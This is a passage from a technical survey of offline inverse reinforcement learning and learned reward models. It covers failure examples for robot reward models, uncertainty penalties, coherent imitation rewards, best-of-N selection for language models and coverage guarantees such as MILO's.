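With five recordings per task, a simulation with plain, untextured objects was as useful as a realistic copy of the scene. With ten, the realistic simulation improved the reward, while the plain one made it worse than it was without fine-tuning.

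#### Rewards on the real robot

The more important test is whether the reward trains a better policy. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot for three tasks, using the best amount of data from each source. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Kinesthetic teaching had the highest average, but the sources that were easier to collect were competitive.

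Each average covers 60 trials, so 60% and 73.3% are 36 and 44 successes. A difference of eight successes could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain. The improvement over the original reward is more convincing, though much of it comes from one task.

That task was stacking cups, where training on the original reward cut the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. The model predicted about half the possible progress before any cup moved, because some cups were already stacked. When the task was removing a lid, the policy succeeded 80% of the time after training on the original reward and 70% to 100% of the time after training on the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning did not always help.

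A person also supplemented the learned reward by marking whether each episode succeeded. An offline learner would have no such signal to limit the damage from a bad reward.

Test scores were a poor guide to which reward would work best on the robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between ranking accuracy and policy success was 0.40, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation, but their comparison included an untrained reward model and early checkpoints, and large differences in accuracy are easier to detect. A test on recorded rollouts can probably identify a broken reward, but it seems much less useful for choosing between reasonable ones.

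### Whether the failures have to be real

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that good robot reward models need real examples of bad behaviour. It tested three existing models on pairs of real rollouts. The models preferred the same rollout as a person 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool use (guessing gives 50%). In one video, all three models give high rewards to a robot that lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid.

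One of the three had trained on rewound videos as failures, so its errors can't be due to a complete lack of negatives. Tian and colleagues argue that edited successes don't represent what happens when a policy makes a mistake and then reacts to the result.

They also gave examples of failures to GVL, a method that prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for every frame improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. However, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that failure examples from any source had little effect on GVL. They used an older language model and gave one score per example instead of one per frame, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

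In the robot experiments, failures from every source raised average success, which supports the claim that reward models benefit from training on bad behaviour. The results give less support to the claim that the behaviour has to be real. Simulated failures raised success at pouring from 35% with the original reward to 60%, and 20 real policy rollouts per task made the ranking of test rollouts worse.

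But these results don't show that simulated failures are enough on their own, because Robometer had already been trained on real failures before fine-tuning and the simulated scenes were copies of the test scenes. A fairer test would train one model from scratch on real failures and another on simulated ones, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks. Tian and colleagues also make the more moderate point that synthetic failures should complement real ones, which fits the evidence so far.

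They also consider the objection that a model could estimate its own uncertainty instead of learning from failures. They reply that with only successes, it is very hard to measure how often a model approves of bad behaviour. This applies directly to offline inverse reinforcement learning, where the demonstrations contain no known failures to check the reward against.

### What a learner with only demonstrations can use

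Editing successful videos is the only way of making failures described here that works from demonstrations alone, though Lee and colleagues still needed pretrained models to write and check the new instructions. Edited videos also contain only recorded states. In the five-state chain, cutting the expert's walk short could teach the network that state 2 is worth less than state 3, but no edit would show it state 5. When the reward is for one fixed task, there is also no instruction to change.

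The other sources need a simulator, a robot or a person willing to fail on purpose, and a way to label the result. Unlabelled diverse data with the positive-unlabelled correction are more realistic for many offline learners, and can include states that the expert never visited. This approach requires a rough estimate of how much of the data is good, with no labelled failures to check it against.

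## Placing the caution outside the reward network

Sampled negatives build caution into the reward itself. Several methods instead put the caution in the planner, the value function, the design of the network, or the final step that picks an answer. These methods do not need a sampler to determine which unfamiliar states get a low reward. But the reward may stay wrong outside the data, in which case it is safe to use only with whatever supplies the caution.

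### A penalty in the planner

Offline ML-IRL, the method of Zeng and colleagues, fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded transitions and then fits the reward by maximum likelihood. This is a two-level problem:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)-U(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

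In the lower line, the planner looks for the best policy inside the learned model $\hat T$, under the reward minus a penalty $U$ that is large where the model is uncertain. The upper line adjusts the reward so that this policy gives the expert's recorded actions a high probability. One choice of $U$ is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. CLARE compares the same quantity with its threshold $u$.

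The method still has negatives, because it uses the ordinary maximum-entropy reward update, with the policy's visits taken from the model. The penalty changes only which states the policy visits, not the update itself, so it makes negatives rarer in the uncertain regions.

In the five-state chain, walking from state 3 to the overrated state 5 is worth 17.2, and staying is worth 10. If the planner subtracts a penalty $U$ from the reward for every state-action pair that the expert never used, the penalties for walking to state 5 and staying there add up to $10U$, because the expert used none of those pairs. The planner therefore stays in state 3 once $U$ exceeds 0.72. If we ignore the entropy bonus, its visits now match the expert's, so the gradient is zero and the reward in state 5 remains 2. That reward is still wrong, and a planner without the penalty would walk to state 5 again.

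The policy depends only on $r-U$, so if the penalty $U$ is 0.3 on a demonstrated pair, training can raise the reward there by 0.3 to compensate. Offline ML-IRL therefore keeps demonstrations that CLARE would discard, which seems the better choice. But the learned reward then includes a correction for the model's uncertainty, which is unrelated to what the expert wanted.

#### What the likelihood guarantees

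The expert acted in the real environment, while the planner works in the model, and this mismatch makes the likelihood hard to optimise directly. Zeng and colleagues optimise a surrogate instead: the expert's return under $r-U$, minus the value that the planner expects in the model. They prove that the surrogate differs from the likelihood by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}\big[D_{TV}(T,\hat T)\big],$$

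where $C$ bounds the value function. Only errors on pairs that the expert visits count, so the recordings don't have to cover the whole state space. If the reward is linear in fixed features, every stationary point of the surrogate is also a global optimum. For a neural network, the proof promises only an approximately stationary point.

The guarantee covers how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions in states the expert visits. It doesn't bound the error of the reward anywhere else.

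#### Results and later comparisons

For the lower level, Zeng and colleagues used MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning method that subtracts model uncertainty from a known reward. The table gives average returns over six seeds with 5,000 expert pairs. ValueDICE matches the expert's occupancy measure without a dynamics model.

| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL, medium data | 2,453 | 7,641 | 3,989 |
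| Offline ML-IRL, replay data | 3,046 | 9,237 | 3,995 |
| Offline ML-IRL, medium and expert data | 3,347 | 11,231 | 4,201 |
| ValueDICE | 3,073 | 1,125 | 3,191 |
| Cloning the expert | 2,801 | 4,472 | 2,329 |
| Expert | 3,512 | 12,175 | 5,384 |

Returns rose when the recordings included expert behaviour, as the theory suggests. With medium data alone, the method lost to cloning on Hopper.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reward transfers. They used the reward learned from the medium and expert data to label the transitions in the replay dataset, then ran MOPO on the result. The policies did about as well as those learned on the replay data directly. This shows that the reward is useful on other datasets, but MOPO's own penalty still kept the policy away from unfamiliar states.

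A later comparison was much less favourable to Offline ML-IRL. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) learn a distribution of rewards for each state-action pair instead of a single number. They trained experts to avoid rare, large penalties, such as the 70 points the simulated cheetah could lose at random for running above a speed limit. From ten demonstrations on the cheetah task, Offline ML-IRL scored 826, cloning 2,828 and the new method 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540. Offline ML-IRL also came last on the other two robots.

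Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to a dynamics model trained on data from the ordinary task. The laws of motion are the same in both tasks, so the problem is probably the data's coverage. Robots that ignore the penalty may rarely move the way a cautious one does. If so, the failure is consistent with the theory, which requires an accurate model wherever the expert goes.

On the standard tasks, their figures for Offline ML-IRL are identical to those Zeng and colleagues published for medium and expert data. The new method was slightly ahead on Hopper and Walker2d and well behind on Half-Cheetah (7,779 against 11,231), though Wu and colleagues report 11,239 when the new method has the same amount of data. The cloning score in that comparison is less trustworthy. The Half-Cheetah score of 623 and its standard deviation both match CLARE's in the earlier paper, so the entry is probably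 in the wrong row.

### A penalty in the value function

BiCQL-ML, by Park, learns a reward without a dynamics model or a separate policy. It alternates between fitting a Q-function with CQL under the current reward and updating the reward. The natural reward update, increasing the likelihood of the expert's actions under a policy $\pi_Q$ proportional to $\exp Q$, has zero gradient because this likelihood does not depend on the reward once the Q-function is fixed.

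Park instead fits the reward by regression to

$$Q(s,a)-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a'),$$

which Park calls a soft advantage. An advantage normally compares an action with the value of the same state. This quantity subtracts the discounted value of the next state, so it is the reward that would make the current Q-function consistent.

The table solution for CQL shows what the regression does. Subtracting the discounted next value from CQL's Q-value leaves the current reward minus the penalty:

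$$r(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r(s,a)-\beta\left(\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Each round therefore moves the CQL penalty into the reward. The reward for an action rises if the action appears in the data more often than $\pi_Q$ picks it, and falls otherwise. With $\beta=0$ the reward would never change, so the penalty supplies the entire learning signal.

The update stops when $\pi_Q$ picks the recorded actions as often as they occur in the data. At that point, $\pi_Q$ matches the expert's policy if all the data come from the expert, or the average behaviour of everyone in the dataset if the data are mixed. In Park's equation, the regression runs over the whole dataset, so nothing in the training distinguishes the expert from the rest. The published algorithm uses only expert pairs for the regression, but the frequencies $\pi_D$ still come from all the data.

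In both versions, the regression uses only recorded transitions, so nothing directly constrains the reward elsewhere. CQL lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions in recorded states, but the regression never evaluates the reward on those actions. In the chain, the reward in state 5 would be whatever the network's shared weights produced.

#### The convergence condition

Park proves that the alternation converges to a unique solution if $L_Q\cdot L_{ML}<1$. Here $L_Q$ limits how much the Q-function changes when the reward parameters change, and $L_{ML}$ limits how much the new reward parameters change when the Q-function changes.

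This condition is hard to meet. Park notes that $L_Q$ can be as large as $L_r/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_r$ limits how fast the reward changes with its parameters. With $L_r=1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $L_Q$ can reach 100, in which case $L_{ML}$ would have to be below 0.01. For a reward table, $L_{ML}$ is 1.99, because the new reward is one value minus 0.99 times another, and the two values can move in opposite directions.

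The condition cannot hold if the reward is free to shift by a constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every Q-value, and the regression then returns a shift of $100-0.99\times100=1$. The proof requires the shift to shrink every round, but it stays the same. So does any change of the form $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$. The solution therefore cannot be unique unless a regulariser or a very restricted reward function removes this ambiguity. The proof also assumes that the reward update maximises the likelihood for a fixed Q-function, an update Park had to abandon. The algorithm may still stabilise in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

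#### Results

Park tested BiCQL-ML on four simulated robots with one or ten expert trajectories and reported the results as learning curves. With one trajectory, it beat cloning, Discriminator-Actor-Critic and ValueDICE on three robots, but ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah. With ten trajectories, it matched or beat all three methods on every robot. Park did not compare it with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL.

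SAC trained the policies on the fixed reward without a conservative penalty. This is a fairly strict test of the reward, since the agent could leave the demonstrated states. The good results suggest that the network happened to generalise well on these tasks, although nothing in its training specifically promoted this.

### A reward that returns to zero by design

Network design can also keep the reward neutral outside the data. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first clone the expert to get a policy $\pi$ and then define the reward as

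$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)},$$

where $p$ picks actions uniformly and $\alpha$ sets the scale.

To see why this works as a reward, suppose that $\pi$ is the best policy under some reward $r$ with an entropy bonus. The log-ratio times $\alpha$ is then $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing $Q$ as the reward plus the discounted next value gives

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s).$$

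The reward $\tilde r$ differs from $r$ only by a shaping term with potential $\Phi=-V$, which doesn't change the optimal policy, so the cloned policy is already optimal for $\tilde r$. Watson and colleagues call this property coherence. It lets reinforcement learning start from the cloned policy without first unlearning it.

In a demonstrated state, the expert's usual action gets a positive reward and unusual actions get a negative one. No sampler is necessary, because the action probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. In an unseen state, the policy should fall back to choosing uniformly, which makes the reward zero for every action.

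Suppose that in state 3 of the chain the cloned policy stays with probability 0.9 and moves left or right with probability 0.05 each. With $\alpha=1$, staying earns $\log(0.9\times3)=0.99$ per step and moving right earns −1.90. The reward in states 4 and 5 is zero. Staying forever is worth 9.9, so the planner leaves state 3 only if an error in the network raises the reward in state 5 above about 1.46.

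Such errors are likely in an ordinary network. Its outputs are undefined outside the data, and in continuous control they often collapse to the limits of the action range. Watson and colleagues instead use a wide final layer with periodic activation functions. This approximates a stationary Gaussian process, whose predictions return to a fixed default away from the data. Because the approximation isn't perfect, they suggest optionally refining the reward against data that the policy collects. This refinement reintroduces sampled negatives, because it lowers the reward on the policy's own behaviour.

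A neutral reward also doesn't guide an agent back to the expert's path, because it rates all unseen states equally. In offline tests on simulated robots, no method solved the tasks from a few demonstrations. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between the demonstrations and the other recordings, which makes the reward sparse. With more demonstrations, their method did reasonably well, partly because the cloned policy was already strong.

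#### Fine-tuning large robot policies

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) use the same reward to improve π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. They leave π0.5 unchanged and average its actions with those of a small policy that they train on the log-ratio reward.

The combined policy reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. On a threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%. On a long assembly task, the policy improved only slightly, but it was the only method that didn't get worse. A competing method that learned from a sparse success signal did better on one task.

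On a real robot that pushes a cube along a track, the method reached a near-perfect success rate after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Training π0.5 on 50,000 additional demonstration steps gave a success rate of only about 50%.

These results depended on online fine-tuning, with about 500,000 simulator steps per task and a signal from the simulator when the robot succeeded. They show that the log-ratio can guide a policy that gets fresh experience, but they are weaker evidence about an offline planner, which has to evaluate unfamiliar states without visiting them. Scherer and colleagues also penalised the small policy for moving away from its cloned version, which limited its ability to find errors in the reward.

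### Penalising unfamiliar answers

For language models, caution can be applied after the reward model has scored the answers. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a larger $N$ creates more chances to select an answer that the reward model scores too highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score before choosing.

One method trains a small predictor network to reproduce a hidden layer of the reward model on typical answers. The predictor's squared error $e(x,a)$ is low on answers like those it was trained on and high on others, so it measures how unusual the answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is. The selected answer maximises $r(x,a)-\lambda e(x,a)$. The reward model doesn't change.

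Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder sets. The table gives accuracy at $N=512$, with the best accuracy at any $N$ in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
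| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty stopped most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward. Even on GSM8K, the reward added less than a percentage point at $N=512$. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing typical answers. In the paper's worked example, the answer the penalty rejects did not follow the required format, so better formatting may account for part of the gain.

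A larger predictor reproduced the hidden layer more accurately but gave slightly worse selections, probably because it was also accurate on unusual answers. Predicting the output of a random network, a common technique in exploration, worked much less well than predicting the reward model's own features. At the weight that worked best for the reward model's features, accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.0% with those features and 74.9% with random ones.

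### Good policies from wrong rewards

A similar result for policies makes many offline experiments hard to interpret. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with standard offline algorithms, many of them with the true rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets, the policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than both cloning and the policy that had collected the data. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

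The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic planner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi\text{ staying inside the support},$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward it receives. If every policy that stays inside the support is good, a wrong reward does little harm. In the chain, the expert's recordings contain only three pairs: moving right in state 1, moving right in state 2 and staying in state 3. Just one policy uses only these pairs, and it is the expert's. A strict pessimist would follow it even if the reward in state 3 were −1.

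Recordings from worse policies can have the same bias. In the hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. A pessimistic agent avoids the unknown future after a fall, so it learns to stay upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

The effect weakened on the hopper and walker replay datasets, which contain many ways to stay inside the support, some of them poor. On Half-Cheetah, where all recordings are equally long, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning, except on data from a near-optimal expert, where copying is enough. The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walker, even though it is designed to be conservative.

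A high return from a pessimistic planner therefore doesn't show that a learned reward is right. The theory covers MOPO, the planner in Offline ML-IRL, though Li and colleagues didn't test it. Offline ML-IRL's results on Hopper and Walker2d may thus be partly due to the planner and the data. Its Half-Cheetah results are more convincing. Survival alone gives that robot little advantage, and with medium data the method scored 7,641, well above the 4,472 from cloning the expert.

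#### Tests of the reward itself

The cheapest control is to rerun the same planner on the same data with the learned reward replaced by zeros, random numbers and its own negative. If the return doesn't fall, the learned reward contributed nothing measurable. Li and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for offline benchmarks and turn it into a score for the data:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

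where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 and the worst of the three policies gets 80, the score is 5. If the worst gets 20, the score is 1.25. A learned reward deserves more credit for a good result on the second dataset.

This control shows whether the reward matters inside the data, but not whether it is safe outside them, which can only be tested if the planner is free to leave the data. The most direct test is to train a new agent on the fixed reward in the real simulator, with no penalty and no cloning term, as Yue and colleagues did for CLARE. Another is to compare the learned and true returns of a wide range of policies, including some that stray far from the demonstrations. If the reward overrated a state such as state 5, a bad policy that reached it would have a high learned return.

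Both tests need a simulator or a known reward, so they can validate a method on a benchmark but not a particular reward in a hospital. If the aim is only to imitate the expert, a good policy may be enough, and the reward matters less. The tests are necessary when someone intends to reuse the reward with a different planner.

### Choosing the penalty without the environment

A designer who moves the caution out of the reward must still decide how much to use. Offline ML-IRL requires a scale for $U$, BiCQL-ML requires a value for $\beta$, and the penalty on unfamiliar answers requires a value for $\lambda$. On GSM8K, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 raised accuracy at $N=512$ from 72.5% to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues could measure this improvement because they had the correct answers.

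Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* that in the vast majority of work on offline reinforcement learning, researchers tune settings in the environment used for evaluation. The learner is then not truly offline, and anyone who can't run such trials may be unable to match the published score. Watson and colleagues, for example, report each method's results at its best point during training, which an offline learner couldn't identify.

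Smith and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol that selects settings using only the dataset. They pair it with a deliberately simple method that gives a reward of 1 to the expert's state-action pairs and 0 to all others, then runs offline reinforcement learning. The method adds no settings beyond those of the reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that a version for continuous tasks is competitive with more complicated methods when there are too few demonstrations for cloning to work. The method is a useful baseline for learned rewards because its reward encodes only which pairs the expert used.

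In Offline ML-IRL, tuning the penalty on held-out demonstrations may not work. The policy depends only on $r-U$, so a flexible reward can offset any change in $U$ and predict the held-out actions equally well. The settings would differ mainly in unfamiliar states, where there are no demonstrations to compare them. Choosing between them therefore requires some recordings of what happens in those states.

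## What coverage the negatives can guarantee

The negatives have to cover the places where the reward is too high, and the recordings have to cover what a good policy does. More negatives can lower the reward in more places, but they add no evidence about where actions lead or what the expert wanted.

### Counting the negatives

A negative limits the reward at nearby states only if the reward can't change too quickly. Suppose the reward is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Suppose also that every state $s$ in some region has a negative $s'$ within distance $\delta$, and that training has brought the reward at each negative down to $-m$ or lower. Then

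$$r(s)\;\le\;r(s')+L\lVert s-s'\rVert\;\le\;-m+L\delta.$$

With $m=1$, $L=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the reward is at most −0.5 throughout the region. Suppose the region includes every off-support state that the agent can enter, and the best demonstrated state has a reward above −0.5. Then a planner that has reached that state and can stay there gains nothing by leaving.

Guaranteeing coverage takes too many negatives. The simulated cheetah and walker each have 17 state coordinates. If we rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has ten points per coordinate and $10^{17}$ in total, even without counting the actions. That grid is still too coarse for the example, because the corner of a grid cell is $0.05\sqrt{17}=0.21$ from its centre, which makes the bound at the corner +0.03. A better arrangement doesn't help much. A ball of radius 0.1 in 17 dimensions fills only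 $1.4\times10^{-18}$ of the cube, so covering the cube takes at least $7\times10^{17}$ balls. A million negatives would give a grid with just over two points per coordinate.

A smoother reward needs fewer negatives, but it also spreads the expert's high reward to nearby states. If a demonstrated state has a reward of 1 and the reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, the reward can't fall below zero within a distance of $1/L$, which at $L=1$ is the full side of the cube. Negatives close to the data require a steeper reward, so each one covers less space. If a positive has a reward of 1 and a negative 0.1 away has a reward of −1, then $L$ is at least 20, and a reward below zero is guaranteed only within 0.05 of a negative.

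Full coverage is therefore impractical unless the reward is very smooth or the reachable states vary along only a few independent dimensions. With four dimensions, a grid with the same spacing needs only 10,000 points. Sampling negatives from rollouts can take advantage of this because rollouts stay close to states that the agent can reach, whereas Gaussian noise spreads in all 17 dimensions. But the bound requires a negative near every reachable state, including those that no policy has visited during training.

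### Why a ring of negatives leaks

Surrounding the data with a ring of negatives seems to take fewer samples than filling the space, but it can fail to keep the agent inside. The agent has to cross the ring to get out, but it receives the negative reward only once, as with state 4 in the chain. Suppose the reward is 0.8 in the best demonstrated state, −0.5 in the ring and 1 in an overrated region beyond it. At a discount factor of 0.9, one step at −0.5 followed by 1 per step forever is worth $-0.5+0.9\times10=8.5$. Staying in the best demonstrated state is worth 8, so the planner crosses the ring.

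More generally, let the ring take $k$ steps to cross at a reward of $-p$ per step, let the region beyond it pay $b$ per step, and let the demonstrated state pay $c$. The planner stays if

$$\gamma^k(b+p)<c+p.$$

In the example, a ring two steps wide is enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to be 15 steps wide, or the penalty for a single step would have to exceed 19. Thickening the ring brings back the problem of filling a high-dimensional space. The ring also has to be complete, because a planner will cross wherever the total penalty is lowest, and one thin patch is enough to let it through.

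### Low everywhere, accurate along one policy

Zhao, Wang and Bai give conditions under which a learned reward is safe to plan with, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023). Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, $\pi^*$ the best policy under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat r$. Write $V^\pi(r)$ for the return of $\pi$ under $r$. If $\hat r$ is nowhere higher than $r$, and the two rewards give $\pi^*$ the same return to within $\varepsilon$, then

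$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\;\ge\;V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}(r)-\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward, the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$, and the third because $\hat r$ is accurate for $\pi^*$. So the learned reward has to be accurate along one good policy, but elsewhere it only has to be no higher than the true reward.

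Zhao and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the reward never being too high. We can't check this everywhere with sampled negatives, but the first inequality concerns only $\hat\pi$, so a state whose reward is too high does no harm if $\hat\pi$ never visits it. Min-max training therefore needs negatives only in states the current policy visits, far fewer than it would need to cover the whole space.

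### MILO and partial coverage

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for MILO, a min-max training method. The learner has a small set $D_E$ of expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from other policies, which may be much worse than the expert. MILO learns costs instead of rewards, so a negative here is a state-action pair whose cost goes up in training.

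MILO first fits a dynamics model $\hat T$ to the transitions, along with an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. The theory assumes that, with high probability, $\sigma$ is at least as large as the model's error at every pair, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted next-state probabilities. MILO then solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_E}[f(s,a)],\qquad b=H\min(\sigma,2),$$

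where $\mathcal F$ is a set of candidate costs between 0 and 1, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The maximisation finds the cost under which the policy compares worst with the expert, and the minimisation changes the policy to close that gap. The penalty $b$ plays the same role as $U$ in Offline ML-IRL. It includes the factor $H$ because one wrong transition can change the cost of every later step.

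The transitions have to satisfy partial coverage. If $d^E$ is the expert's frequency of a pair and $\rho$ is its frequency in the transitions, the condition is

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^E(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}<\infty.$$

Theorists call such a ratio a concentrability coefficient. If a pair takes up 20% of the expert's steps and 1% of the data, its ratio is 20. If the pair is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite, and improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, according to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Partial coverage ignores pairs that the expert never uses, so in the five-state chain it requires only the expert's three pairs. Global coverage requires a finite ratio for every policy.

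The same state-action pair may never recur in a continuous space, so Chang and colleagues also give a version based on features. It compares, in every direction of feature space, the average squared size of the expert's features with that of the data's. This ratio can be finite even when the ratio of frequencies is infinite.

Conditions of this kind are now standard. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes one, and PET's coverage coefficient serves the same purpose for preferences. Zeng and colleagues require a number of transitions that depends on how many states and state-action pairs the expert visits.

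#### Why the expert's pairs are enough

For any fixed cost, the penalty makes a policy's total in the model at least as high as its real cost. MILO chooses the policy with the lowest penalised total, and the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. The chosen policy therefore can't cost more than the expert's penalised total, which exceeds the expert's real cost only because of uncertainty on the expert's own pairs. The full proof also has to account for the search over costs and the finite number of demonstrations. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, it gives

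$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^E)\;\le\;8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[\min(\sigma,1)]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}},$$

where $J$ is the total cost of an episode, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate costs, $n_E$ is the number of expert pairs, and $\delta$ is now a failure probability. Under partial coverage, the first term vanishes as the number of transitions grows. The second grows only linearly with the horizon, while the corresponding bound for behavioural cloning grows with its square.

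The first term is extremely loose. At a horizon of 100, no policy's total cost can exceed 100, but the term is 80,000 times the mean uncertainty on expert pairs, so it is informative only if that mean is below 0.00125. In a table with 100 states and four actions, the paper's formula for $\sigma$ reaches that level after about 25 million recordings of each pair the expert uses, for $\delta=0.05$. The second term needs much less data. With a million candidate costs, 3,500 expert pairs bring it down to 10. The theorem is useful for showing which data matter, but not for estimating how much data a real task needs.

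Coverage may not be sufficient either. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes a result in which no polynomial amount of data is enough to solve the task, even though the concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

Without any transitions from other policies, the expert's recordings have to cover what the learner might do instead. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitation through value functions and proves that its lower bound for offline learning no longer applies if the expert explores enough. The paper measures this exploration by the largest ratio, in any state, of a learned policy's visits to the expert's visits. The amount of expert data in the paper's bound grows with the fourth power of this ratio, so doubling the ratio multiplies that amount by 16. In the chain, the ratio is infinite if the learner might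 enter state 4.

#### Experiments with few expert samples

The practical version of MILO measures uncertainty by the largest disagreement within an ensemble of models and adds a behavioural cloning term. Chang and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, using a million transitions per robot from policies that earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return. They kept the expert datasets very small (100 state-action pairs for the humanoid) because cloning does well with a whole expert trajectory.

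MILO did better than behavioral cloning and ValueDICE on all five robots. It came close to the expert on three of them, and on the other two, the walker and the humanoid, it reached expert level with one trajectory's worth of expert pairs. It generally performed worse without the penalty.

Chang and colleagues then replaced the transitions with recordings from worse policies. The table gives returns as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over five seeds.

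| Robot | Original transitions | From a policy about half as good | From a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The theory would predict the collapse on Half-Cheetah if the slower policy never ran the way the expert does. But the test used the recorded policy's return as a stand-in for coverage, and MILO starts with one pass of cloning on these recordings, so worse recordings give it a worse starting policy too.

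### A guarantee for the policy, not the reward

MILO's solution is a policy whose expected cost is close to the expert's under every candidate cost function. The theory assumes that the true cost function is one of the candidates, so the policy does well under it without anyone having to identify it.

For the same reason, the final cost function may contain little information. In the chain, once the policy copies the expert exactly, every reward, even table B, gives the policy and the expert the same return. The loss then stops keeping the reward in state 5 low, unless the method stores its old negatives.

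A second planner may choose a different policy, for example because it searches harder, drops the uncertainty penalty or faces new dynamics. The first inequality in the argument above must then hold for the new policy, but it was never checked for that policy during training. CLARE's bound has the same limitation.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this risk for a specific use of the reward. They look for the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the evidence. Many imitation algorithms already do this for the task of imitating the expert. But most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating the loss this could cause.

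We can calculate the worst-case loss in the chain if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we know where every move leads. Copying the expert in the same chain loses nothing, because the expert is optimal under every reward that fits. But suppose state 3 closes, and the agent has to choose once between staying in state 2 and staying in state 4. One reward that fits gives 1 to states 2 and 3, another gives 1 to states 3 and 4, and both give 0 elsewhere. The wrong choice loses 10, and tossing a coin loses 5 on average under either reward. More demonstrations in the original chain would not reduce this loss.

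### Which rewards offline data can identify

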